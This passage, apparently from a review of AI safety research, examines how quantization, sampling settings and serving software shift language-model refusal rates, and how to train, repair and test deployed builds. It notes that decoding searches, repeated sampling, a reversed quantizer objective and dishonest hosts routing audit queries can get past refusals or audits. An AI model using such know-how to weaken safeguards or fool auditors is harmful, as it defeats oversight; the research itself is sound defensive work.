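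Optimizing for one known procedure suits a company that runs the model on its own servers and controls every setting. It takes little more compute than ordinary training, provided the company can simulate the procedure. InfAlign takes this approach, as does training an image model directly on the deterministic sampler that users will run. A developer who publishes weights for download has no single procedure to optimize for, because users choose their own settings.

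A model can be trained for good average behavior across inference procedures. This takes only modest computation, because the software can draw one procedure at random for each batch of training data. But the average requires a weight for each procedure, and the publisher of a downloadable model can only guess how people will run it. A model can also behave well on average but badly under one procedure.

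Optimizing for the worst case doesn't require weighting the procedures, but the software has to measure the loss under every procedure to find the worst one. With ten procedures, each update takes about ten times as much generation. Training can also get stuck on a procedure it can't improve. If the set includes a 2-bit build that writes gibberish, that build will have the highest loss whatever the training does, and the other procedures will be ignored. The defense described earlier that trains a model under the most harmful amount of activation noise comes close to this objective, though it covers only one kind of disturbance.

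### Which behavior should stay the same?

Nobody would want T(π) to be identical for every T. Temperature would then do nothing, and best-of-N would have nothing to choose from. A more sensible goal is for the decision to stay the same while the wording varies:

P(refuse | x, T_i) ≈ P(refuse | x, T_j) for all i and j

A model that refuses everything is perfectly consistent across procedures, and so is one that refuses nothing. Training for consistency therefore only makes sense alongside a loss that rewards the right decision, including on harmless requests.

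Training a model to have wide margins helps its behavior hold across several procedures at once. In the two-way model, keeping the refusal rate above 95% at T = 2 requires refusal to lead by at least 5.9 logits, which gives a refusal rate of 99.7% at T = 1. With the same margin, a rounding error with σ = 2 flips the decision only 0.16% of the time. The margin protects less well against repeated sampling, since someone who draws 100 replies at T = 1 still has a 24% chance of getting at least one compliant answer.

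Borderline requests are the hard case. To give them wide margins, training has to make the model strongly favor either refusal or compliance on each one. If training makes the model favor refusal on every request that looks risky, the model becomes more consistent but less useful.

### Training in the precision of use

The obvious way to prepare a model for 4-bit weights is to train it with 4-bit weights. Rounding makes this difficult because a small change to a weight usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero and training can't use it to update the weight.

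Quantization-aware training gets around this by keeping a precise copy W of each weight. The model computes its output with the rounded weight Q(W), and the update to W treats the derivative of rounding as 1:

W ← W − η · ∂L/∂Q(W)

Here η is the learning rate. With a grid spacing of 0.1, the model uses 0.3 for a weight of 0.34. If a larger weight would lower the loss, repeated updates raise the precise copy until it passes 0.35, and the model then starts using 0.4.

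Training with quantization matches the precision used at inference, but it still preserves only what its loss measures. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared three quantization methods that include some fine-tuning. LLM-QAT applies quantization-aware training to all the weights. QLoRA freezes the quantized weights and trains small added matrices (adapters). AQLM quantizes a finished model and then fine-tunes it. All three used ordinary conversations as training data. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that got a harmful reply.

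| Method | Llama-2-7B, 8 bits | Llama-2-7B, 4 bits | Gemma-7B, 8 bits | Gemma-7B, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 17.1 | 18.5 | 23.7 | 25.3 |
| LLM-QAT | 15.1 | 16.9 | 18.4 | 20.7 |
| QLoRA | 41.7 | 42.3 | 37.1 | 39.4 |

The 16-bit originals scored 0.3% and 9.2%. Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to quantization, but the 8-bit models did nearly as badly as the 4-bit ones, even though their rounding errors were much smaller.

 

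Fine-tuning on data without refusals probably caused most of the damage. Chen and colleagues give no figure for a 16-bit model fine-tuned on the same conversations, which would have settled the question. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the 16-bit Llama model reached 50.0%, compared with 71.2% for LLM-QAT at 4 bits.

The loss function seems to matter more than the precision. When Chen and colleagues followed LLM-QAT with DPO on pairs chosen for safety, the rate fell from 16.9% to 1.5% with the model still at 4 bits.

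Reinforcement learning can also run in the same numerical precision the model will use after training. In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built software that converts the weights to 8-bit floating point after every update and loads them into the inference engine. They trained the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B on mathematics in three ways, capping importance weights at 2 in all three.

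When only reply generation ran at 8 bits, the gap between the two engines grew until it spiked around step 700, and accuracy fell sharply. When the updates also ran at 8 bits, the model learned about as well as in the BF16 run and solved roughly 55% to 60% of the AIME 2024 problems. Using the same format in both engines helped, as it did in the switch to FP16 described earlier.

The 8-bit e4m3 format covers a narrow range, and a training run that also used it for gradients collapsed after about 500 steps. In one type of expert layer, an average of 5% of the gradient blocks had exceeded the format's range. Using e5m2, which has a wider range but less precision, for the gradients prevented the collapse.

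Qiu and colleagues showed that low-precision training can be stable, but they measured only mathematics, so its effect on refusal remains unknown. They also optimized for one known procedure.

### Making the weights less sensitive

Another approach is to look for weights that tolerate disturbance in general. Liu and colleagues, who defined the robustness gap described earlier, do this with zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the direction of improvement from the loss alone. Each step works as follows:

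1. Draw a random direction v with one entry for every weight.
2. Measure the safety loss f at θ + βv and at θ − βv, where β is a small number.
3. Divide the difference by 2β to get the slope along v, and move the weights along v in the downhill direction.

As a formula, the estimated gradient is

g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) · v

If β is 0.001 and the two losses are 0.52 and 0.48, the slope is 20, so the weights move in the direction of −v.

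The method never measures the loss at θ itself, only at disturbed copies. Averaged over many directions, its steps therefore reduce the average loss around θ, which for small β is approximately

f(θ) + (β²/2) · (sum of the curvatures of f at θ)

Suppose one solution has a loss of 0 and a total curvature of 100, and another has a loss of 0.1 and a total curvature of 1. With β = 0.1, their average losses are 0.5 and 0.105. Ordinary training would favor the first solution, while training on the average loss would favor the second, where the loss surface is flatter.

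Zeroth-order steps are slow because each one explores so few directions. Liu and colleagues therefore trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for safety with 100 ordinary steps on 800 examples, followed by only 10 zeroth-order steps. In another version, they disturbed each layer separately with noise and with quantization, then applied the zeroth-order steps only to the four layers where the disturbance raised the safety loss most. The table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that got a harmful reply.

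| Condition | Original | Ordinary safety training | Plus zeroth-order steps | Plus steps on chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 10.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0 | 9.0 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7 | 14.7 | 14.0 | 12.3 |
| Weight noise | 16.7 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| Activation noise | 20.3 | 15.3 | 14.4 | 13.7 |

Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement, even under quantization. With 4-bit weights, it cut the rate by 12 points, and the zeroth-order steps cut it by another 2.3. The percentages imply a test of 300 requests, so that last gain is seven replies. The gain is larger when measured by refusal phrases, with non-refusals falling from 41 to 25.

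Flatness probably does not explain the gain. A flatter minimum should help most against random noise in the weights, which the method trains against, but the plain version left the rate under weight noise unchanged. The zeroth-order steps may instead have moved the weights enough to change the rounding error, and Kaya's experiments show that such errors can shift refusal in either direction. Testing several quantized builds of each model would distinguish the two explanations.

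Choosing layers helped more than the plain version against noise and 4-bit activations, but removed the gain with 4-bit weights. In Qwen2-7B, the plain version lowered the rate with 4-bit weights from 8.7% to 7.7%, and under weight noise it raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

Some evidence suggests that the type of step matters. Under every disturbance, the average rate of harmful replies was higher after ten more ordinary steps than after ten zeroth-order steps. Liu and colleagues also prove that one sufficiently small zeroth-order step narrows the expected robustness gap. The proof assumes that ordinary training has fully converged, which 100 steps don't guarantee.

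The method takes little extra compute. The zeroth-order steps took 152 seconds, compared with 1,147 for the ordinary training, and needed about a third of the memory. They barely changed perplexity, which the ordinary training had already raised from 8.28 to 9.41. Liu and colleagues did not measure over-refusal in either stage.

### Training refusal beyond the first tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues, who described shallow alignment, proposed a remedy that doesn't depend on knowing what will disturb the model. They take a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They place the first k tokens of the harmful answer in the reply, with k chosen at random, and train the model to continue with the refusal. The loss also includes ordinary requests x′ with good replies y′, to preserve usefulness:

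−α · E[log π(r | x, h_1 … h_k)] − (1 − α) · E[log π(y′ | x′)]

Here α sets the balance between the two kinds of data.

This training gives the model chances to refuse after a compliant opening, but it doesn't prevent the opening itself. In the earlier example, such chances cut the share of harmful answers from 5% to 0.4%. The same protection should apply whether the opening came from a high temperature, a rounding error or a relaxed acceptance rule in speculative decoding.

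Qi, Panda and colleagues tested part of this prediction. The new training reduced the success rate of an attack that searches over decoding settings from more than half of one set of harmful requests to about a tenth. The training didn't vary the decoding settings, so this is evidence that the protection carries over to another procedure. They did not test quantized copies. Kaya's forced start, which begins each reply with a compliant opening, would be a natural test.

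The training with random blanks that protected diffusion language models works on a similar principle.

### Changing what the quantizer preserves

A developer can also leave the model alone and change the quantizer's objective. Wee and colleagues rotate and rescale the weights and activations before rounding, in ways that would cancel out without rounding. They choose the rotations and scales with a contrastive alignment loss, which compares the quantized model's next-token probabilities with those of two reference models:

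KL(p_tuned ‖ p_quantized) − α · KL(p_base ‖ p_quantized)

The first term pulls the quantized model toward the fine-tuned original, and the second pushes it away from the base model, which had no safety training. To reduce noise, the first term covers only the 500 tokens to which the fine-tuned model assigns the highest probability, and the second covers the 500 tokens whose probabilities differ most between the fine-tuned and base models.

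Suppose there are only two tokens, and the fine-tuned model refuses with probability 95% and the base model with 30%. One quantized version refuses with probability 90%, another with 98%. The first term is almost the same for both (0.017 and 0.016), so ordinary quantization would barely distinguish between them. With α = 0.75, the full contrastive loss is −0.76 for the version at 90% and −1.58 for the one at 98%, so minimizing it strongly favors the version that refuses more often.

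In this example, the loss keeps falling as refusal rises past the fine-tuned model's 95% toward 100%. Wee and colleagues state that the unfiltered loss with α = 1 is lowest when the quantized model matches the fine-tuned one exactly, but this is wrong because the second term can grow without limit. In their experiments, the unfiltered version at α = 1 raised perplexity to about 69,000. The filtered version stayed stable, and rotations and scales can change a model only so much, so the overshoot may be small in practice. Still, a loss of this form could cause over-refusal, which they did not test for.

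Their main results use 4-bit weights and activations. The table gives accuracy on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test of safety knowledge. The ordinary loss comes from OSTQuant, which learns the same kinds of rotations and scales.

| Model | 16-bit original | 4-bit, ordinary loss | 4-bit, contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.6 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.0 | 48.9 | 49.7 |
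| Qwen2-7B | 69.4 | 66.5 | 66.8 |

Only the Llama-3.1 gain is sizable, and it depends on the settings. The score was 58.1 with α = 0.5 and 59.0 with α = 1. Wee and colleagues report these settings on the same benchmark as the final result, which may make the one they chose look better than it is. Kharinaev and colleagues' experiment showed that SafetyBench can also miss a complete loss of refusal. Wee and colleagues' comparison of quantizers on AdvBench is more relevant, and there the contrastive loss gave Qwen2-7B the lowest rate of successful jailbreaks.

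The method needs 128 samples of ordinary text and access to the base model, which many developers don't publish. For Llama-2-7B, it took 26 minutes on one GPU, compared with 22 minutes for the ordinary loss. It had little effect on capability. Average accuracy on 11 general tasks rose by 0.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 1.1 points for Llama-2-7B.

### Repairing a quantized model

Q-resafe, a method from Chen and colleagues, repairs a model that has already been quantized. For each training prompt, it collects one reply from the original model and one from the quantized model and labels the original model's reply as preferred, so no human has to judge the replies. It then applies DPO with the quantized model as the reference and rounds the updates to that model's format, so the repaired model stays in low precision.

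To save time, Q-resafe updates only the weights that seem to matter most for safety. It scores each weight w by |w · ∂ℓ/∂w|, where ℓ is the negative log-probability of a reply. The score estimates how much ℓ would change if the weight were set to zero. By default, Q-resafe updates the 60% of weights with the highest scores. The table lists several repairs of 4-bit versions of Llama-2-7B and the percentage of AdvBench requests that got a harmful reply after each one.

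| Repair | After LLM-QAT | GPU hours | After QLoRA | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9 | – | 42.3 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12.4 | 8.4 | 26.9 | 3.4 |
| DPO | 1.5 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Q-resafe | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

Q-resafe and ordinary DPO both brought the rate close to the original model's 0.3%. Selecting which weights to update saves computing time but doesn't make the model safer. In a separate test, the rate was 1.6% after updating every weight, 1.8% after updating 60% of them, and 13.9% after updating 20%. The 42.2% rate with no updates shows only that the model needed a repair, though Chen and colleagues cite it as evidence that selection is critical.

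The repair still worked fairly well when the training data included ten harmful examples. The repaired 4-bit Llama gave harmful replies to 13.5% of requests, compared with 71% to 85% for the three methods without a repair. At 2 bits and with harmless data, the rate after repair was 12.4%.

The repair did not make the model much less useful. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored from 1 to 10, the repaired Llama scored 7.1 and the original scored 6.65. On AlpacaEval, a test of helpfulness, the repaired model's win rate was 69.7%, slightly below the original's 71.4%.

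Q-resafe needs the original model, or another well-aligned one, to supply the preferred replies. *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model* (Le, 2026) proposes a different repair for quantized models, by projecting their adapters back onto directions associated with safety.

### Using quantization to undo other damage

Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, use quantization to repair safety that a model lost during later fine-tuning. They begin with the aligned model as it was before that fine-tuning. In each layer, they train a simple linear classifier to separate the activations of harmful requests from those of harmless ones. They then quantize the fine-tuned model and choose the scales and clipping limits with a loss that depends on the request:

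harmless: ‖Wh − Ŵĥ‖²

harmful: λ · log(1 + exp(−(c · ĥ + b)))

W and h are the original weights and activations, Ŵ and ĥ are the quantized ones, and c and b define the classifier. On harmless requests, the quantizer is optimized to preserve the layer's output. On harmful ones, it pushes the activations toward the side the classifier labels harmful, where the aligned model would have refused. The loss is 2.13λ for an activation with a classifier score of −2 and 0.13λ for one with a score of +2.

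Tan and colleagues tested the method on models fine-tuned with data that was 10% harmful. The quantized versions used 8 bits for weights and activations.

| Model | Harmful replies (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 44.2 → 8.7 | 48.3 → 47.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.1 → 4.0 | 68.8 → 66.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.4 → 5.8 | 74.3 → 72.8 |

The quantization step needs 150 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones, but no written refusals. It can repair a 7-billion-parameter model in about 40 minutes on a single consumer GPU. The classifiers need another 1,000 requests, but a developer can reuse them for every model fine-tuned from the same original.

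With 4-bit weights, the repaired Llama gave harmful replies to 13.6% of requests, and its accuracy fell to 45.4%. With 4-bit activations as well, the harmful rate was 2.9%, but accuracy fell to 28.4% and the replies became incoherent, so Tan and colleagues rightly don't count the lower harmful rate as an improvement in safety.

By adjusting only scales and clipping limits, an 8-bit quantizer changed Llama's harmful rate by more than 35 points but its accuracy by only half a point. A quantizer with the opposite objective could presumably remove refusal with as little effect on accuracy. This is consistent with Egashira and colleagues' finding that a model can behave well until someone quantizes it.

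### Does the protection carry over?

Q-resafe includes one of the few tests of a repair under other decoding settings. Chen and colleagues tested a version that omits DPO, keeps the most safety-critical weights at 16 bits, and rounds the rest to 4. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies from Llama-2-7B under four of their six settings.

| Decoding setting | 16-bit original | AWQ, 4 bits | Critical weights at 16 bits |
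|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.95 | 29.8 | 37.1 | 30.6 |
| T = 0.7 | 25.8 | 30.3 | 25.7 |
| Top-k 200 | 18.2 | 35.0 | 18.4 |
| Top-p 0.7 | 25.1 | 42.4 | 25.0 |

The mixed version stayed within 1.3 points of the original in all six settings, so it undid the effect of quantization in each but kept the original's weakness to changes in decoding. If it used the default share of 60%, it would average 11.2 bits per weight, which gives up most of the benefit of 4-bit compression.

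This table shows that AWQ quantization added about 17 points under the same top-p setting, raising the score from the original's 25.1% to 42.4%. Chen and colleagues compare the 42.4% with a score of 0.3% for the original, which is misleading because the 0.3% comes from a test with standard decoding.

The other methods have had narrower tests. Liu and colleagues tested theirs under activation noise, which they had not trained against, and found gains of about one point. Wee and colleagues tested only 4-bit weights with 4-bit activations. Tan and colleagues tested several bit widths, but refitted the quantizer for each one.

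Over-refusal is the larger gap, since none of the four methods has reported results on harmless requests that look harmful. The risk probably differs by method. Q-resafe takes its preferred replies from the original model, so it should teach the quantized model to answer harmless prompts as the original did. The contrastive loss can reward more caution than the original had. Q-realign could push a harmless request toward refusal if the request's activations resemble those of a harmful one. Q-realign's accuracy tests would rarely show this, because they cover general knowledge, arithmetic and the sentiment of movie reviews.

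None of these methods trains one model over random temperatures, precisions and samplers together, which would be the most direct way to optimize the average over a set of procedures. Much of the software needed to do this for language models exists. Qiu and colleagues' software quantizes the weights again after every update, so it could plausibly switch formats and temperatures from batch to batch. Choosing the set would be harder. Refusal depends on the particular build, so training on a few 4-bit formats may not preserve it in another. A developer could test this by leaving one format out of training and then measuring both refusal and over-refusal on it.

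## How should a deployed configuration be tested?

No known training method makes refusal hold in every configuration, so evaluators have to test the one that people will run. The most informative test is to send the same prompts to the original and deployed configurations and compare the two replies to each prompt. The deployed configuration in the test should match what users get, including the quantized file, decoding settings, serving software, system prompt and limit on reply length.

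The prompts should include plainly harmful requests, borderline requests, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Without the harmless requests, extra caution looks like better safety, as it would have for Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit build.

The test should also include some ordinary tasks, because a build that writes gibberish gives no harmful help and can look safe. Patodiya (2026), in *Broken on Arrival*, ran 305 builds from Ollama's official library and found seven that solved at most 6 of 164 programming problems. All seven were 2-bit or 3-bit builds of models with at most 4 billion weights. Patodiya rebuilt five of them from the original weights and got identical results, so those files were not corrupted and would have passed a check for damaged downloads. A screen of 15 short tasks, which took about 30 seconds of generation per build, caught the broken builds.

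The evaluator also needs a comparison that should show no effect. This can be an 8-bit build when testing a 4-bit build, as in Kaya's study, or a second run of the original with new seeds when testing a configuration that samples at random. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) used two runs of the same 16-bit model as a control when looking for hidden 4-bit copies. The control triggered the detector on at most 3% of queries, so the larger signals from some 4-bit copies were real.

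### Flips, shifts and two statistical tests

Suppose that b of n prompts change from refusal to compliance and c change from compliance to refusal. Then

flips = (b + c) / n

shift in refusal = (c − b) / n

The shift describes the average risk over the test set. The flips show how far a result on one prompt still applies, which matters to a developer who has fixed a specific failure. Either number alone can mislead, so a report should give both b and c.

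McNemar's exact test uses only the prompts whose result flipped between configurations. If the change of configuration has no net effect, each flip is equally likely to go either way, and the p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. A high p-value doesn't show that the configurations are equivalent, because a test with few prompts can miss a large shift.

An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a shift larger than a margin chosen in advance. In Kaya's version, a build passes if the whole 90% confidence interval for the shift lies within 5 points of zero. The next table shows both tests applied to invented results.

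| Prompts | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Shift (points) | McNemar p | 90% interval | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | −5.2 to 5.2 | Not shown |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 | −2.6 to 2.6 | Yes |
| 400 | 30 | 10 | −5 | 0.002 | −7.6 to −2.4 | Not shown |
| 4,000 | 230 | 170 | −1.5 | 0.003 | −2.3 to −0.7 | Yes |

Labels flip on 10% of prompts in every row. The first two rows have the same p-value, but only the second is evidence that refusal held. In the last row, the shift is real but smaller than the margin, so the two tests don't contradict each other.

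Kadadekar used small percentage-point bands in the quality audit and notes that the audit did not include a formal equivalence test on every build. So although Q4_K_M changed judged refusal by less than 3 points in the samples, the true shift could be larger.

### How many prompts?

If a share d of labels flips and the observed shift is zero, the 90% interval extends about 1.645 · √(d/n) on either side. To fit it inside a margin δ, the test needs

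n ≈ d · (1.645 / δ)²

With 10% flips, this gives about 110 prompts for a margin of 5 points, 300 for 3 points and 2,700 for 1 point. These are minimums because they assume an observed shift of exactly zero, which is rare even when the true shift is zero. An 80% chance of passing when there is no true shift requires about three times as many prompts (340, 950 and 8,600). The number of prompts needed rises in proportion to the flip rate. In Kaya's forced-start test, two sampled runs of the same model differed on up to 19% of prompts, which would nearly double the requirement.

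Testing both configurations on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed. If the original configuration refuses half the prompts and 10% of labels flip between configurations, using separate sets of prompts would require five times as many prompts in each set for the same precision.

A margin of 5 percentage points may be reasonable for borderline requests, but it is far too loose for plainly harmful ones. A model that answers 0.2% of those could answer 5% after the change, 25 times as many, and still be within the margin. The margin and the number of prompts should therefore depend on the kind of request.

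### Errors in the labels

An imperfect judge can produce flips where the model's behavior hasn't changed. If a judge independently mislabels 5% of replies, two configurations that behave identically will get different labels on 9.5% of prompts. Judge error alone could then account for nearly all the flips in the table above.

Scoring errors that affect both configurations equally also hide part of any real shift. A judge that catches only half of the harmful replies turns a true shift of 10 points into an apparent shift of 5. Errors that are more common in one configuration can create an apparent shift where none exists. Suppose two builds refuse everything, but the second words its refusals differently. A keyword scorer that misses 2% of the first build's refusals and 7% of the second's will report a 5-point loss of refusal. Kadadekar read the replies and found that reworded refusals accounted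 for much of the apparent effect of batching.

Kaya's judge agreed with human labels on 78% to 90% of replies, depending on the model. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.50 and 0.60. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge and the human disagreed on 27.9% of the replies that hit the 128-token limit and 12.9% of those that ended earlier. Tripling the limit on 150 prompts did not remove that model's shift toward harmful replies, so truncation probably didn't cause it. An evaluator can avoid this uncertainty by letting replies run to the length users would see.

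Language-model judges also disagree. In Larsen's study, two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of replies, and their most common disagreement was over whether a reply was a refusal or partial compliance. When Larsen kept only the replies on which they agreed, the share of prompts with varying labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Some of the instability may therefore come from the judges, although the filter also removes replies that really were borderline. Labeling replies only as refusal or compliance avoids some disagreements but hides partial compliance, which *RefusalBench* (2026) found in 9 of 18 frontier models on biology requests that had both legitimate and harmful uses.

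Human labels are the best check, provided the labeler doesn't know which configuration produced each reply. A random sample of the pairs that the judge labeled the same is necessary, as well as pairs it labeled different, because Kaya's human estimate depended heavily on the first kind. Labeling 25 pairs of each kind was too few. The judge's labels put Llama-3.2-3B's forced-start shift within 3 points of zero, but the interval from the human labels ran from −9.1 to 10.7 points.

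### How many replies per prompt?

One reply per prompt is enough for an unbiased estimate of the average refusal rate at any temperature, and adding prompts usually improves that estimate more than adding replies per prompt. Classifying each prompt reliably takes more replies. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the label from one reply, or the majority label from three, matched the majority label from five for Llama 3.1 8B in Larsen's study.

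| Temperature | One reply | Three replies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| 0.3 | 95.1 | 97.4 |
| 0.7 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| 1 | 90.3 | 94.8 |

One reply per prompt at T = 0, or three at T = 0.3, is enough to match the majority of five replies more than 97% of the time. Larsen recommends using all five at T = 0.7 and above, but five replies match their own majority by definition, so the data can't show that five is enough. With several replies per prompt, McNemar's test no longer applies directly. The evaluator can instead compare each prompt's refusal rate under the two configurations and calculate the interval by resampling prompts.

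A majority label also hides rare failures. If a prompt with failure rate p shows no failures in n tries, setting the chance of that, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n:

| Tries without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The approximation is poor below about 20 tries, so the table uses the exact formula. A prompt that fails almost half the time could still produce five refusals in a row. The same rule applies to a whole test set if its prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter. A model that refuses 520 such prompts, once each, could still fail on about 0.6% of all the requests they were sampled from.

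Larsen estimated how many tries a persistent user would need to get a compliant reply. Among the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced at least one compliant reply in 20, the median expected number of tries was two. That median excludes the other 87% of combinations, including any that comply too rarely for it to show up in 20 replies.

### Can a cheaper check replace the test?

Perplexity and text quality are useful for finding broken builds, but they can't replace a refusal test, because the quantization results show that refusal can change while both stay steady.

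Kadadekar's alternative is the score based on refusal wording mentioned earlier, called the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI). It uses four features: the share of refusals with the most common opening, the proportion of distinct openings, the entropy of the openings (how evenly they are spread), and the average length of a refusal. For each feature i, Kadadekar takes the size of the change from the original model and rescales it to a number φ_i between 0 and 1 across all the builds. The index is

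RTSI = Σ_i w_i · φ_i

The weight w_i is proportional to how strongly the feature correlates with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk and a score of 0.40 or more as high risk.

Kadadekar had fitted the index to the same builds it was scored on, so a second check left out one build at a time and recalculated the weights from the other 44. The index still flagged all ten builds that had lost refusals with little or no loss of quality, but the features and cutoffs were still based on all 45. Ten out of ten is also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. The proportion of distinct openings alone caught nine of the ten, so the other three features added little. Kadadekar advises recalibrating the index before using it with other software.

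The index also saves less work than it seems to, because calculating it requires replies to harmful requests from both the original and the new build, and an evaluator who has those replies can have them judged directly. It is more useful for deciding which builds' replies humans should label first.

### Do hosted copies match the original?

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, whose copies often differ from the developer's version. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared samples from 31 hosted versions of four Llama models with samples from Meta's published weights. Eleven of the hosted versions had detectably different output distributions.

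More recent comparisons show large differences in capability between hosts of the same model. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, describes a test of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on competition mathematics, where several hosts scored 93.3%, Microsoft Azure scored 80.0%, and a company that sells compressed models scored 36.7%. Azure was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the requested reasoning effort, a fault that checking the model's numerical precision would not have revealed. After a fix, Azure's score rose to 93.3%.

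The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6, another open model, scored from about 80% to below 40% on a science benchmark, depending on which of 15 hosts ran it. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* lists several causes, including replies cut off early and token limits lower than advertised. The test also counted failed requests as wrong answers, so part of the gap reflects overloaded servers rather than the model's behavior.

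None of these tests measured refusal. In a personal blog post, *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, ndurner mentions that gpt-oss-20b's scores on security tests sometimes differed by 10 points or more between two combinations of hardware and software, but one informal report is weak evidence.

Some developers now test the hosts that run their models. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, from the developer of the Kimi models, reports that many complaints about poor scores came from wrong decoding settings. The developer now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 on its own service when the model reasons, and it publishes a tool for testing other hosts. The tool checks settings, image input, mathematics, tool use and coding, but not refusal. The full test takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each, so a few hundred paired refusal prompts would add little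 time.

Outsiders can also test for changes that a host hasn't disclosed. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that checks using only the host's output text are poor at detecting quantization, but checks using token probabilities detect it reliably if the auditor has a reference copy of the model. Text can be enough if the host shares its random seed. *DiFR* (2025) compares each token with the one the reference model would have produced from the same seed, and it detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

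These methods detect differences in output, which may not include differences in refusal. Kaya's 8-bit builds changed the text of most replies without measurably changing the rate of harmful replies. A positive result is still a good reason to repeat the safety test, preferably with new prompts. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest host could recognize unusual queries and send them to the original model. Public sets of harmful requests would be easy to recognize.

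### What do developers disclose, and what does official guidance ask for?

A published refusal rate is hard to compare with a deployed copy's unless the developer states the precision, decoding settings and reply limit used to measure it. There appears to be no systematic survey of how often developers' system cards give these details for safety tests. Disclosure is inconsistent even for capability tests. Epoch AI notes that benchmark reports often omit the prompt and temperature, and it measured 55% for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a benchmark where the model's developer had reported 65%. Kimi's developer does give the temperature, top-p and token limit for its published capability scores.

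A deployed configuration can include a second model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safety classifiers that pass flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8. *Permission Denied* (2026) tested coding agents with these classifiers on, and Opus 4.8 took part in 27.6% of 801 trials, while Anthropic reported 20.9% for the same benchmark. Testing Fable 5 without the classifiers would have measured a configuration that ordinary customers can't use.

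Official guidance supports realistic testing in general terms. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends that outside evaluators make tests reflect the conditions of use as far as practical and check automated scoring against human judgments. But it mainly covers capability and explicitly excludes refusal testing. It builds on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

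The European Union's code for general-purpose AI comes closer to a requirement for companies that sign it. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), asks developers to describe each version of a model on the market and how the versions differ in risks and safeguards. Safeguards must also suit how the developer releases the model. According to the International Network, an appendix requires evaluations to show external validity, meaning that results hold under real-world conditions. A quantized release could reasonably count as a separate version, but the measures on evaluation, safeguards and model versions don't mention numerical precision or sampling settings.

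The chapter is also relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission. It would not cover a volunteer who publishes a 4-bit copy of a 3-billion-parameter chat model, even though the clearest shifts in refusal so far come from such copies.
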